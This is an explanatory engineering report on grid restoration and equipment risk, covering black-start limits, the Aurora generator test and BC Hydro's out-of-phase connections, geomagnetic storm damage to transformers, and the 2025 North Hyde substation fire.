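Substations have batteries that power the relays, circuit breakers and communications when the grid is down. These batteries usually last for hours, but in 2025 the last Spanish transmission substations to be restored went more than 15 hours without grid power. Once a battery is flat, the control room can no longer monitor or control that substation remotely, and crews have to travel there with portable power or operate it by hand. An early delay in restarting the grid can therefore slow every later step.

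Gas pipelines and processing plants use electricity, so a blackout can cut off fuel to the gas-fired units meant to restart the grid. OK Energy Today's *FERC and others say Texas relies too much on natural gas* (2023) reports that, after its follow-up study of Texas, FERC advised grid operators to include a variety of fuel and non-fuel options in their restart plans. Water behind a dam and fuel oil stored on site are two such options.

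Restarting a grid requires many switching steps in the right order, and staff inexperience is a constraint because most operators will never have done it for real. The Iberian panel recommended joint exercises at least every three years for transmission operators, distribution companies and large power stations. The exercises should cover who controls an island's frequency, because conflicting instructions can bring the island down.

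Black-start tests cannot fully reproduce a blackout, because operators will not cut power to a whole region to test a generator. NYISO, New York's grid operator, requires a full test at least every three years for steam units that provide black-start service. The unit must start through a cranking path isolated from the rest of the grid, but a cold unit may draw power for its own equipment from the live grid until it has warmed up, which it could not do in a real blackout. The Iberian panel also wants a test every three years and, according to Digital Substation, after any significant change to voltage-control or protection systems.

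The rarity of blackouts is an obstacle for AI as well. INESC TEC's Ricardo Bessa warns that they leave too little historical data for training and can unfold faster than an AI model can respond. Speed is less of a problem in the restart than in the cascade, because there are minutes between steps, but the shortage of data affects both. If an AI agent running a restart connected too large a block, it would probably lose the island, and operators would have to begin that part again, delaying the restart by perhaps an hour or more. Synchronising two islands incorrectly could be much worse, because closing the breaker while they are out of step can damage the generators on both sides.

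## The Aurora generator test and accidental out-of-phase connections

A single routine command, closing a circuit breaker, can connect a generator out of phase and wreck it in a fraction of a second. In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a U.S. Department of Energy research site, deliberately connected a diesel generator out of phase in what became known as the Aurora test. Crews elsewhere have accidentally done the same to much larger machines, with results ranging from no visible damage to more than three months out of service.

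### The test in Idaho

The Department of Homeland Security and the laboratory wanted to show that someone could remotely destroy a machine on the grid through its computer controls. The laboratory bought a diesel generator and connected it to a substation. Accounts of the generator's size differ. *The True Story of the Computer Worm*, Gizmodo's excerpt from a 2014 book by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes a 27-ton machine with a 5,000-horsepower engine. Other accounts give 3,000 horsepower and an output of 2.25 MW, which are consistent with each other. A 2007 Associated Press report, quoted by the security specialist Schneier in *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct*, wrongly called it an industrial turbine, which could easily have led readers to conclude that the laboratory had wrecked a power station's main turbine.

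On 4 March 2007 a computer program repeatedly opened the generator's breaker and closed it out of phase. Officials from Washington, power company executives and NERC staff watched on a screen from about a mile away. In Zetter's account, the first jolt made a loud snap and a brief shudder. The second threw out bolts and bits of rubber, and white smoke followed the third. After a fourth jolt the machine stopped, and black smoke poured out.

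The whole test took about three minutes, including pauses for the researchers to assess the damage. The rubber came from the coupling, a flexible joint that cushions shocks between the engine and the generator. Once the coupling had broken up, the diesel engine tore itself apart. When the researchers dismantled the generator, they found that it had overheated. The engineers had modelled the test for weeks, but its violence still surprised them.

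### Torque and current at the moment of connection

The rotor of a running generator is a spinning magnet that produces a voltage in the stationary windings around it. The rotor's position sets the timing of the voltage wave. If the grid's wave is at the same point when the breaker connecting the generator to the grid closes, there is no voltage difference across the breaker and almost no current flows. Otherwise the difference drives a current through the windings, and the magnetic field of that current pulls the rotor towards the position that matches the grid. A large grid has hundreds of other rotors turning together, so nearly all of the movement is in this one.

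Engineers measure the mismatch as an angle. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so at 180 degrees one wave is at its peak while the other is at its trough, and the voltage across the breaker is twice the normal value. The textbook estimates of the peak current and peak torque are

current = (2V ÷ X) × sin(δ/2)

torque = (V² ÷ X) × (sin δ + 2 sin(δ/2)),

where δ is the angle, V is the voltage and X is the total reactance between the generator's internal voltage and the grid. Reactance is the opposition that coils and lines offer to a changing current. All the quantities are fractions of the machine's rated values, so a V of 1 means normal voltage and a torque of 1 means the torque at full load.

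The torque formula has two parts because the current does. One part is an ordinary alternating current, which pulls the rotor steadily towards the grid's position and gives the sin δ term. The other is a temporary direct current, which arises because the current in a coil cannot change instantly. As the rotor turns past the field of this direct current, the torque on it swings back and forth once per cycle. The formula adds the two torques at the moment when they push hardest in the same direction.

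*A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, by Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, gives the figures for a 526 megavolt-ampere (MVA) hydroelectric generator in British Columbia. The reactances of the generator (0.180), its transformer (0.147) and the grid beyond (0.048) add up to a total reactance, X, of about 0.375. Connecting the generator at a phase difference of δ produces a torque of (sin δ + 2 sin(δ/2))/X times the rated value. At 10 degrees, sin δ and 2 sin(δ/2) are both 0.174, so the torque is 0.348/0.375, or 0.93 times the rated value, slightly less than the machine carries at full load. At 180 degrees, the two terms are 0 and 2, so the torque is 5.3 times the rated value.

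| Angle between the waves | Peak torque (multiple of rated) | Current (multiple of rated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 30 degrees | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 60 degrees | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 120 degrees | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 180 degrees | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The torque rises quickly at small angles, so generator standards advise closing within 10 degrees. It peaks at 120 degrees and then declines, because its steady component weakens as the waves approach opposition. The current keeps rising up to 180 degrees.

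Whether a generator survives an out-of-phase connection depends partly on what its designers had to allow for. Standards require it to withstand a sudden short circuit at its own terminals. For the Canadian machine, the torque from such a fault would be about 5.6 times the rated value, slightly more than a connection at 180 degrees produces and about a fifth less than one at 120 degrees. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) gives a general rule that the worst out-of-phase connection is harsher than a terminal short circuit unless the transformer, lines and grid outside the generator have more than about 1.6 times its own reactance. A long line or a weak grid therefore reduces the torque. In the Canadian case, the outside reactance was only 1.1 times the generator's own.

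The industry standard that EPRI quotes warns owners to expect serious repairs after the worst out-of-phase connections, including partial or total rewinding of the stationary coils, or extensive repair or replacement of the rotor. Each milder one also uses up some of the shaft's resistance to fatigue. EPRI does not say how much damage a given torque causes, because that depends on the whole mechanical system and the shocks it has already taken.

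### The dispute over protection

After the Department of Homeland Security released the video in 2007, many engineers doubted that it reflected a real power station. Generators normally have a synchronism check, a relay that blocks the closing command unless the voltages on both sides of the breaker nearly match. Some claimed that the laboratory had switched this protection off.

Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant, rejected this claim on the trade site Control Global. He wrote that independent consultants had set up the protection to industry standards, that industry observers had reviewed it, and that it included synchronism checks and vibration sensors. *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, which Weiss wrote for Power Magazine in 2013 with a colleague and staff from two utilities, repeats that nobody had disabled the synchronism check. It also concedes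 that little public documentation of the test existed. So the evidence that normal protection was in service comes from people who were campaigning for utilities to buy extra protection, and outsiders could do little to check it.

Protection engineers made a better argument than the claim that the test was rigged. In *Myth or Reality*, Zeller (2011), who works for the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, agrees that standard generator protection would not stop a well-executed attack. He mostly recommends using existing relays better. Because a synchronism check covers only the breaker it controls, he wants one at every point where two parts of the system could join, along with a short enforced delay before a breaker can close again. He also argues that the danger varies by site, with little risk to a backup generator that runs only when disconnected from the grid, for example.

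If the Idaho machine had a working synchronism check and still broke, Weiss's statement that such a check "will not protect you" is consistent with Zeller's view that the usual arrangement is inadequate. They disagreed about the remedy. Weiss wanted utilities to install dedicated devices that disconnect rotating machines before an out-of-phase reconnection can reach them, and Power Magazine put the price at less than a few thousand dollars each. Zeller, whose employer sells both relays and dedicated devices, thought owners could get much of this protection from functions already in their relays, though he accepted that some sites would benefit from a special device.

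The dedicated devices must recognise when a generator has lost its connection, which EPRI found hard to distinguish from a large but harmless change in load. A device that is too sensitive disconnects healthy generators, as happened in Iberia in 2025, and one that is not sensitive enough reacts too late. EPRI also held that relays cannot replace physical and computer security, which should remain the first line of defence.

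NERC notified the industry in June 2007 and issued a formal recommendation in October 2010. Nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners had to report their progress every six months, but they did not have to install anything. By 2013, only two utilities were installing protective devices, according to Power Magazine, which partly blames NERC's own advice. NERC had told utilities to classify relays that could cause such damage as critical computer assets, and the magazine argues that the extra regulation and audits may have discouraged them from installing the devices.

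Weiss and his co-authors are right that out-of-phase connections can damage generators and that ordinary protection can leave gaps, though correct checks at every breaker would close many of those gaps cheaply, as Zeller argues. The Aurora test involved one machine at one site, so only a survey of actual installations could show how many generators remain exposed.

### From a diesel set to a large turbine

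The test is also weaker evidence about large machines than the video suggests. Williston and Finney (2011), in *Consequences of Out-of-Phase Reclosing on Feeders With Distributed Generators*, simulated out-of-phase connections for two small generators on a local distribution line. For a 52 kilovolt-ampere (kVA) set, connecting 120 degrees out of phase produced more than twice the torque of a short circuit at its terminals. For a 2,500 kVA set, the two torques were about equal. The lines and transformers between a generator and the grid have little reactance in proportion to a very small machine's size, so they limit the torque less than they would for a larger machine.

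The Idaho generator was close in size to the 2,500 kVA set. If its connection resembled the simulated one, each jolt put about as much torque on the generator as designers have to allow for in a short circuit. The repeated jolts and the weakness of the coupling and engine would then explain much of the destruction. A power station's steam turbine has no diesel engine, but its long, heavy shaft can twist and oscillate after a sudden jolt. The test did not measure how such a shaft would respond.

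The same simulations showed a risk to customers' equipment. When a breaker cuts off a local line with a small generator still running, motors on that line stay in step with the generator as it drifts out of step with the grid. In the model, reclosing the breaker subjected a 10-horsepower motor to about 12 times its normal torque. Williston and Finney rated such an event very unlikely because several safeguards have to fail first.

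Accidents with large machines are better evidence than the test on this point. Nagpal and colleagues report that an out-of-phase connection damaged the rotor of an 800 MVA steam generator and put the unit out of service for 98 days. The total cost was about $16 million, including about $7 million for repair, transport and labour. So a large turbine generator can break, though the owner was able to repair this one.

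### British Columbia, December 2021

The hydroelectric generator in the worked example was connected out of phase twice within a week. It belongs to BC Hydro, British Columbia's public utility, and had been out of service while crews replaced its transformer and modernised its controls. Staff normally connected it through a 16 kV breaker next to the machine, but they could also use a 500 kV breaker in the switchyard as a backup. The crew had to test the backup method before returning the generator to service.

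The backup method compared the two voltage waves using a small instrument transformer that passed a copy of the grid-side voltage to the control panel. An installer had replaced this transformer and connected two of its wires the wrong way round. The terminal labels were hard to see, so the installer had followed the layout in the wiring drawing, which showed the terminals in the opposite order. The reversed wires inverted the signal, so the instruments showed the waves in step when they were exactly opposed.

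Three devices could have caught the error. An automatic synchroniser timed the connection, a relay checked the timing, and a dial called a synchroscope showed the phase angle to the staff. All three took their signal from the same instrument transformer, so they were all wrong in the same way.

A routine test with the machine under load should also have exposed the reversed wires. The worker measured the voltage on one side of the instrument transformer but did not record it on the other. Whoever typed up the official report used the previous generator's report as a template, and the template's perfect readings remained where the new ones were missing. The report passed review with those readings in it.

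On 3 December 2021 the crew closed the 500 kV breaker. Another generator at the plant, which was producing about 385 MW, tripped at once. The crew found an error in that generator's speed-control software and took this to be the cause. They suspected that the connection had been somewhat out of phase, perhaps because the breaker had closed a little late, but they did not consider that the waves might have been opposed.

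Four days later the crew tried to connect the generator more gently, closing the breaker by hand while watching the synchroscope instead of using the automatic synchroniser. They closed it when the dial showed the generator in phase with the grid, but it was exactly 180 degrees out of phase. For a few seconds the generator ran as a motor, drawing 105 MW from the grid. It then settled into step, and the crew raised its output and carried on with a 30-hour test of the new transformer.

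They began to doubt the connection only after that test, because a perfect manual closing should have caused hardly any disturbance. The recorded data showed that the current had reached about five times the rated value and the torque about four times, against the 5.3 that the formula gives as a maximum. In 2018, lightning had struck a line 91 kilometres away and put 2.3 times rated torque on a similar generator at the plant. That disturbance lasted about a twentieth of a second, whereas the one in 2021 lasted more than a second.

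Nobody had felt anything, because the generator is inside a mountain with the switchyard on top. Several protective relays had detected abnormal conditions, but none tripped the generator, because each was designed for a different fault and most operated only if the disturbance lasted. BC Hydro had used a dedicated relay for out-of-phase connections for more than 20 years, but only on the 16 kV breaker. Engineers feared that on the 500 kV breaker, large currents passing through the switchyard would falsely trigger the relay.

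Crews then inspected the rotor, windings, transformer, speed control and breaker, and saw no sign of damage. Two sections of insulating bushings on the conductors leading out of the generator failed a high-voltage test, and the crew replaced them with spares. They could not establish whether the out-of-phase connections had caused the failures. The generator went back into service without a long repair, but it is unknown how much of its working life the two jolts used up.

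A trip might not have been the right response anyway. A high-voltage breaker interrupts alternating current when the current passes through zero, which normally happens twice in each cycle. After an out-of-phase connection, the temporary direct current can shift the whole wave to one side, so that it doesn't reach zero for a while. BC Hydro judged that tripping the 500 kV breaker would be a safety risk, having seen five fairly new 500 kV breakers fail in ten years while interrupting offset currents, some of them catastrophically. Nagpal and colleagues suggest an alarm instead, or a signal that opens the lower-voltage breaker beside the generator, where the electric arc helps bring the current to zero.

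### How often it happens, and how it goes unnoticed

Out-of-phase connections occur more often than many of the faults for which generators have standard protection, according to Nagpal and colleagues. Wiring errors are the most common cause, and they show up at the first connection after someone has altered the circuits. The low likelihood that Williston and Finney give applies to a different case, small generators left running on a disconnected line.

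Like the crew in British Columbia, staff at another plant missed an out-of-phase connection. Their control room was about 30 metres from the generator, but they reported a perfect connection because the panel showed a phase angle of zero degrees when the real angle was 180 degrees. The very large current caused the sensors of a relay meant for short circuits to give false readings, and the relay happened to trip, ending the event after about a tenth of a second.

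In a third case, one of a generator's two relays tripped in the same accidental way, while the other, of a different make, did not. Plant staff concluded that the relay that had not tripped had failed to detect a short circuit inside the machine. They spent a long time searching for a damaged winding before anyone worked out that there was none and that the connection had been at fault. Without the mistaken trip, they might have repeated the bad connection, as the Canadian crew did.

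Nagpal and colleagues recommend two precautions. The synchroniser and the relay that checks it should take their signals from separate instrument transformers, so that one wiring error cannot affect both. Before the first connection after any change, staff should also compare the new circuit's readings with those of a system known to be correct, while the machine is running safely connected through that system. Either step would probably have revealed the reversed wires.

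### Commands that interrupt and commands that destroy

Most commands that power network operators can give, such as opening a breaker or lowering a generator's output, only reduce the power delivered, and the machines can usually be restarted. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers took over control systems and opened breakers, and crews restored power within hours by closing them again.

Opening a breaker does little damage partly because other devices deal with its side effects. When a generator is disconnected from its customers, the steam or water keeps pushing the turbine and the rotor speeds up. Suppose the spinning parts store as much energy as the machine produces in five seconds at full output. If the full flow of steam continued for one second after the disconnection, the stored energy would rise by a fifth and the speed by nearly 10%. After five seconds the energy would have doubled and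 the speed would have risen by 41%. The force pulling the rotor apart grows with the square of the speed, so it would also have doubled. Normally the speed control shuts the steam valves, and a separate overspeed device does the same if the control fails. If someone had overridden both, an ordinary disconnection would wreck the machine.

| Command | What happens to the machine | What normally limits the harm | Likely work afterwards |
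|---|---|---|---|
| Open a breaker | It loses its load and speeds up | Speed control and overspeed protection | Restart |
| Lower output | It runs more lightly | Other generators, then load shedding | Reset or restart |
| Connect out of step | Torque and current reach several times the rated values | An independent synchronism check | Inspection, repair or replacement |
| Remove protection | Nothing until the next fault | Someone noticing in time | Reset if caught, otherwise repair or replacement |
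| Override cooling or speed limits | Heat or mechanical stress builds up | Separate local limits | Repair or replacement |

The commands in the lower rows differ in how much time they leave to correct a mistake. A bad connection does its damage before anyone can react. Removing protection may do no damage for months, and restoring it fully corrects the mistake if no fault has occurred in the meantime. Overriding a cooling limit falls between the two. The windings keep producing heat while less of it escapes, and restoring the cooling does not repair insulation that has already overheated.

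Restricting an AI agent to commands from the upper rows for safety would rule out much useful work, including any restart of a dead grid. Closing a breaker is harmless or destructive depending on the angle at that instant, so the decision has to rest on a measurement, not a list of permitted commands. An agent that trusted the synchroscope in British Columbia would have closed the breaker at the same moment as the crew. A check with its own wiring, which the agent could neither change nor override, would have stopped both the agent and the crew. A simple alarm on the generator's current would not have prevented the connection on 3 December, but it would have warned the crew before they repeated it on the 7th.

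## Geomagnetic storms and the loss of many transformers at once

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the Sun. It can drive unwanted current into power lines across a whole continent, so it is one of the few natural events that could cause the loss of many large power transformers at once. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for nine hours and charred a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Some engineers expect that a much stronger storm would cause a blackout of hours or days, while others expect it would ruin hundreds of transformers and lead to shortages lasting a year or more.

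### From the Sun to the power line

Storms that threaten power grids usually start with a coronal mass ejection, in which the Sun throws out a cloud of charged particles and magnetic field. The cloud takes 14 to 96 hours to reach the Earth, according to NERC's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* (2012). Chen (2026), in *Superstorm and GIC in May 2024*, traces the May 2024 storm to at least five such clouds, which travelled at about 1,000 kilometres a second and arrived on the afternoon of 10 May.

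The cloud's arrival sets off currents of millions of amperes in the upper atmosphere, mostly at high latitudes. Surges in these currents change the magnetic field at the ground, which produces a voltage in the ground and along any long conductor. Most high-voltage transformers have a connection to earth, called the neutral, so a line with a transformer at each end forms a loop with the ground. The voltage drives a geomagnetically induced current around this loop, which enters the line through one transformer and leaves through the other. The current varies over seconds to hours, so slowly compared with the grid's frequency that it behaves almost like a direct current.

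For a single isolated line,

current = field × length ÷ (resistance of the line + resistance of the transformers and earth connections),

where the field is in volts per kilometre (V/km). Suppose the field is 1 V/km, the line has a resistance of 0.01 ohms per kilometre, and the rest of the loop adds 1 ohm. A 100-kilometre line then carries 50 amperes, a 200-kilometre line 67 and a 400-kilometre line 80. The gain shrinks because a longer line also has more resistance, and the current can never pass 100 amperes. Doubling the field, however, always doubles the current.

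The rock under the line strongly affects the electric field. NERC estimated that the strongest field in a hundred years would be about 20 V/km over poorly conducting rock, as in Quebec, and 5 V/km over more conductive rock, as in British Columbia. Its estimates were a tenth as large south of a geomagnetic latitude of about 50 degrees (latitude measured relative to the Earth's magnetic pole).

### Saturation for half of each cycle

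A transformer passes power between its windings through the magnetic field in a steel core. Steel can carry only so much magnetic field before it saturates, and designers choose a core just large enough to stay below that limit in normal use. A geomagnetically induced current adds a constant field to the alternating one. The two fields add up during one half of each cycle, pushing the core into saturation, and partly cancel during the other half.

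While the core is saturated, the winding draws a sharp pulse of extra current to support the same voltage. NERC simulated this for a 100 MVA transformer that normally needs an average of 2.2 amperes to magnetise its core. The pulses peaked at 390 amperes with 20 amperes of steady current in each phase (one of the three conductors that make up a line), and at 745 amperes with 47.

The extra field leaves the core and passes through the steel tank and the tie plates, the straps that hold the core together. There it induces small circulating currents that heat the metal and can scorch the paper insulation nearby. The pulses also distort the grid's smooth wave by adding harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the normal frequency. Because the pulses do almost no net work, the transformer draws far more reactive power than usual. At Salem in 1989 the increase was 50 megavars, or 14% of the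 transformer's rating.

Three-phase transformers with all their windings on one three-column core resist saturation well, because the constant field has no complete path through steel and has to cross the oil to the tank. Large units built as three separate single-phase transformers saturate at much lower currents, because the constant field has an easy path through each core.

### Which happens first

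A storm can threaten both the grid's voltage and its transformers, but the voltage can collapse within seconds, while heat damage takes minutes. If the voltage collapses first, protective relays disconnect the lines and generators, the alternating field disappears, and the heating stops. If operators maintain the voltage, the transformers keep heating for as long as the storm-induced current lasts. A grid with a large reserve of reactive power is therefore less likely to black out, but its transformers are more likely to be exposed to heat.

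NERC reports that a tie plate in one 750 MVA transformer heats up with a time constant of about five minutes, so that

temperature rise = final rise × (1 − e^(−minutes ÷ 5)).

A current that would eventually make the plate 150 degrees Celsius hotter warms it by 39 degrees in a minute and a half, 95 in five minutes, and 143 in fifteen. If the grid collapsed in the first two minutes, the plate would avoid most of this heating.

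### Quebec, 13 March 1989

Hydro-Québec's main lines run about 1,000 kilometres from hydroelectric stations in the north to Montreal and Quebec City, over rock that conducts electricity poorly. The western lines relied on static VAR compensators, devices that quickly adjust reactive power to hold the voltage steady. Seven compensators tripped within 59 seconds, starting at 2:44:17 a.m., because their protective relays were sensitive to harmonics and responded to the distorted wave as if it were an overload.

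Nine seconds after the last compensator tripped, all five western lines disconnected, which removed 9,500 of the grid's 21,500 MW of generation. Automatic load shedding could not make up for a loss that large. The eastern lines separated six seconds later, and the whole grid was down 18 seconds after that. The collapse took about a minute and a half from the first trip, and more than six million people lost power.

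NERC found no equipment in Quebec that the geomagnetically induced current had damaged directly. But when the grid separated and shed its load during the collapse, the voltage jumped and damaged the insulation of two generator transformers, a shunt reactor and a transformer that served one of the compensators. So a collapse protects transformers from heat but can expose them to overvoltage. Hydro-Québec still restored power the same day.

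Hydro-Québec later made the relays less sensitive and began replacing old ones with digital models that filter out harmonics. It also installed capacitors in series with most of its long northern lines to increase their capacity. Capacitors block direct current, so they also keep much of the storm current out of the grid.

### Salem and South Africa

The Salem transformer went through the same storm, but its grid kept operating. During the storm the transformer became noisy and combustible gases built up in its oil, a sign of overheated insulation. The plant took it out of service a week later. Inspectors found burnt connections between parallel low-voltage windings in two of its three single-phase units. The connections had an old design that let the stray field drive large circulating currents. Salem's second reactor had a transformer of the same design, and another storm that September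 may have caused minor damage to it.

Other transformers overheated in March 1989 without failing. At the Allegheny Power System's Meadowbrook substation, paint discoloured on a transformer tank where the steel had reached an estimated 400 degrees Celsius, but an internal inspection found no damage. Two transformers in southern England reportedly failed during the storm, though NERC had no details.

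The South African cases are harder to judge. A severe storm struck at the end of October 2003, and another followed on 20 November. According to NERC, six large transformers at three power stations of Eskom, the national utility, tripped or came out of service between 17 November 2003 and November 2004. Engineers had assumed that South Africa was too far from the magnetic poles for storms to matter. Gaunt and Coetzee (2007), in *Transformer failures in regions incorrectly considered to have low GIC-risk*, compared calculated and measured currents with the gas records and the damage, and concluded that storm currents may contribute significantly to such failures. Gaunt (2014), in *Reducing uncertainty*, adds that the onset of damage coincided very closely with the storm. SANSA, South Africa's space agency, reports that a winding damaged by the storm melted within a few weeks, shutting down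 a 665 MW generator.

Other engineers disputed the link. The inspections found only small areas of damaged paper, and in transformers with corrosive oil, mild heating may be enough to start a chemical reaction that ends in an electrical breakdown. The best evidence for the link is that recorded gas levels rose soon after the storm. The evidence is weaker for the transformer that tripped a year later. The storm probably damaged some of these transformers, but their oil and earlier condition may have determined which failed.

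### Several hundred transformers, or a blackout

Kappenman (2010), in *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, simulated storms much stronger than that of 1989. In one, which he expected about once in 30 years, the magnetic field changed by 2,400 nanotesla a minute, or roughly 5% of the Earth's normal field. About 216 U.S. transformers would receive a greater total exposure than the one at Salem had. He also modelled a storm twice as intense. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the U.S. government, summarised his worst case as millions of people without power for months to years while utilities replaced the damaged equipment.

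Two years later an industry-led task force at NERC concluded that voltage collapse, rather than mass transformer failure, was "the far more likely result" of a severe storm. It expected damage to be mostly limited to some older designs and transformers near the end of their lives. Kappenman had also expected collapse, and his maps marked large regions where it could happen. They disagreed about how many transformers would also fail.

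How many transformers a storm would damage depends partly on where the strongest fields occur. Kappenman placed the most intense disturbance at a geomagnetic latitude of 50 degrees in one scenario and 45 in another, which would bring it over densely populated states. In NERC's scenarios, the field drops by 90 percent south of about 50 degrees. Moving that boundary by a few degrees therefore changes the estimated current in many transformers tenfold, and researchers have few very large storms from which to locate it.

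Kappenman and NERC also judged the transformers differently. Exceeding Salem's exposure is a reasonable warning sign for transformers with the same weak connections, but Kappenman applied it to other designs as well. NERC estimated temperatures for two particular transformers and compared them with an industry guideline of 200 degrees Celsius for metal parts during short emergencies. Both stayed below it in the 5 V/km storm. In the worst case, the 20 V/km storm, currents were more than ten times those of 1989. The 750 MVA unit reached 130 degrees, but a 400 MVA unit exceeded 200 degrees for 14 minutes. Two transformers are too few to show how common units that would overheat like this are.

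Kappenman added up the current over the storm, but a transformer would stop heating once its grid collapsed. This suggests that his total is too high wherever collapse would come early. However, storms come in pulses, and restored transformers could be exposed to another pulse in the same storm. He analysed four intense periods on 13 and 14 March 1989, and the last two began after Quebec's nine-hour blackout had ended.

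### What tests and later storms have shown

Several companies have passed direct current through transformers to measure the heating. Hydro-Québec applied 75 amperes for an hour to single-phase transformers, and the hottest tie plate rose 52 degrees above the surrounding oil. The Finnish grid operator Fingrid raised the neutral current in steps of 10 to 15 minutes to 200 amperes, about four times the level in a typical storm, and its transformers suffered no damage. Tokyo Electric Power applied the equivalent of 400 to 600 amperes per phase to scale models for up to half an hour. The hottest part reached about 110 degrees, but the researchers considered the heating too brief to shorten a transformer's life appreciably.

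The tests support NERC's view that a sound transformer tolerates a few minutes of large current. They do not cover old transformers with damp insulation or the type of connection used at Salem, so they do not show how many weak units remain in service.

The storm of May 2024 was among the most severe in twenty years, according to *GIC–Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports the highest peak currents in a NERC database that goes back to 2013, with more than 90 amperes in a transformer neutral in five of NERC's six regions. The grid served all its customers throughout the three days. Operators reported five equipment events: two outages of voltage-support equipment, one outage of an overvoltage protection device, one generator outage, and one reduction in a generator's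 output. NERC also noted isolated effects on transformers, but Olson lists no transformer failures.

A neutral current of 90 amperes means 30 amperes in each of the three phases, the lower of the two levels at which Kappenman listed transformers as at risk. Some transformers therefore reached that level in 2024 without any reported failure. This weakens the case for treating 30 amperes per phase as a danger sign by itself, but the 2024 peaks may have been much shorter than the exposure he feared, and they provide little evidence about his higher level, 90 amperes per phase.

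Good preparation may also have helped in 2024. NERC reports that forecasts gave operators time to schedule extra generation and cancel some line maintenance. In New Zealand, operators disconnected selected lines under a plan adopted in 2023. Mac Manus (2025), in *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 Gannon G5*, reports a peak of about 113 amperes in a transformer in Dunedin, compared with about 200 in a simulation without the disconnections. The country lost no supply. Disconnecting lines leaves fewer paths for power, so the operators gave up some reserve against other faults to reduce transformer heating. An AI agent whose only goal was to avoid outages could easily misjudge this trade-off, because a hot transformer keeps supplying customers until it fails.

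FERC ordered NERC in 2013 to write mandatory standards for geomagnetic storms, but GAO's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2018) still described the severity of the threat as unclear. Secure the Grid Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, argues that the current NERC standard is too weak. It also objects that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on that standard when it rejected a petition for new rules in May 2025. The group says the commission also relied on an untrue claim that 80% of the largest transformers can resist the currents these storms induce.

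### How many have failed together

The largest group of transformer failures linked to one stormy period is the six in South Africa, spread over a year. The transformers damaged in March 1989 included the one at Salem, the three in Quebec that suffered from overvoltage and, according to unconfirmed reports, two in England. Nobody has recorded a storm that destroyed dozens of transformers, and NERC considers the loss of a few unlikely to threaten a large grid.

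This record covers too few years to rule out a mass failure. The great storms of 1859 and 1921 happened before high-voltage grids existed. If a storm strong enough to ruin many transformers came once a century on average, the chance of not seeing one in the 37 years from 1989 to 2026 would be about 69%. The lack of such a disaster is therefore good evidence that storms like those of 1989 and 2024 don't ruin many transformers at once, but only weak evidence that much stronger storms wouldn't.

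A stronger storm would still not harm every transformer equally. Heating varies widely between designs, even between transformers that look alike, so a storm would probably mainly damage units that share a weakness, as may have happened with the two transformer sets at Salem. The best predictor of a common-cause loss is the number of transformers of one vulnerable design that carry large currents in the same region, rather than the total number the storm reaches.

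The effect of losing transformers also depends on the network. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated the failure of transformers at the ends of long lines without series capacitors in the western U.S. and Canadian grid. It found no substantial risk to the grid as a whole, because there were relatively few such lines. The insurer Lloyd's (2013) estimated that a storm as strong as that of 1859 would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of losing power for between 16 days and two years, with the duration depending largely on the supply of spare transformers. Kappenman thought sharing spares would be largely unworkable from New England to Pennsylvania, because the transformers there have so many different voltages and designs. That variety also makes a single weakness less likely to affect all of them.

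## Replacing a large power transformer: lead times and spare stocks

On 20 March 2025 a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London, cutting power to 71,655 customers and closing Heathrow Airport for most of the next day. Engineers had reconnected every household by lunchtime that day, but they did not expect a new transformer until early 2026. Buyers in the United States often wait longer. The average lead time there passed two years in 2024.

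### The North Hyde fire

The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, the company that operates Great Britain's electricity system, reconstructs the failure at North Hyde. Three transformers there lowered the voltage from 275 kV to 66 kV for the local network. Two normally carried the load, and the third was kept energised as a standby. The two that carried the load had stood side by side since 1968 with no fire barrier between them. The standby unit, built in 2010, was about 30 metres away.

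At 23:21 a short circuit destroyed one of the transformer's bushings, the insulated connectors that carry high-voltage conductors through the steel tank. Protective relays disconnected the transformer in about 110 milliseconds, as designed, but its oil caught fire. Disconnecting a transformer can protect it from faults elsewhere on the grid, but can only limit the damage from a fault inside it.

The standby transformer took over automatically, and for 28 minutes no customer lost power. During that time, wind blew heat onto the cabinet holding the neighbouring transformer's protection wiring, and the exploding bushing probably threw porcelain at one of that transformer's bushings. The neighbouring transformer tripped at 23:49. The standby unit was undamaged, but it lost its supply at the same moment because the two shared a connection to the transmission grid.

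British planning standards require the network to withstand one unexpected loss, even while another part is out for planned work, but not two within half an hour. The fire was a small-scale common-cause loss, since it destroyed only one transformer but put all three out of service.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 March, 23:49 | North Hyde lost all supplies |
| 21 March, 00:47 | About 42,000 customers had power again |
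| 21 March, 09:49 | Crews re-energised the 66 kV substation from Iver, a neighbouring substation |
| 21 March, 12:24 | The last households had power |
| 21 March, 14:23 | Heathrow had re-energised its whole internal network |
| 22 March, 02:22 | The undamaged transformer at North Hyde was carrying load |

The rest of the grid was barely affected. North Hyde was supplying 96 MVA, about 0.4% of national demand that night, and the local distribution company could carry that load over existing lines from Iver. Smoke and firefighting caused most of the delay in restoring power. Crews spent four hours isolating and earthing equipment before firefighters could safely enter, and smoke kept the distribution company from re-energising the outdoor 66 kV equipment until morning.

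Two of Heathrow's three supply points never lost power. However, each supply point fed different parts of the airport, and engineers had to move the load between them by hand, which took the 10 to 12 hours they had planned for. Hello Rayo's *Heathrow shutdown* reports that no flights operated until about 6 p.m., and Cedrec's *Heathrow substation fire blamed on preventable safety failures* (2025) reports more than 1,300 cancellations. A spare transformer would not have reopened the airport any sooner, but faster switching between supply points might have.

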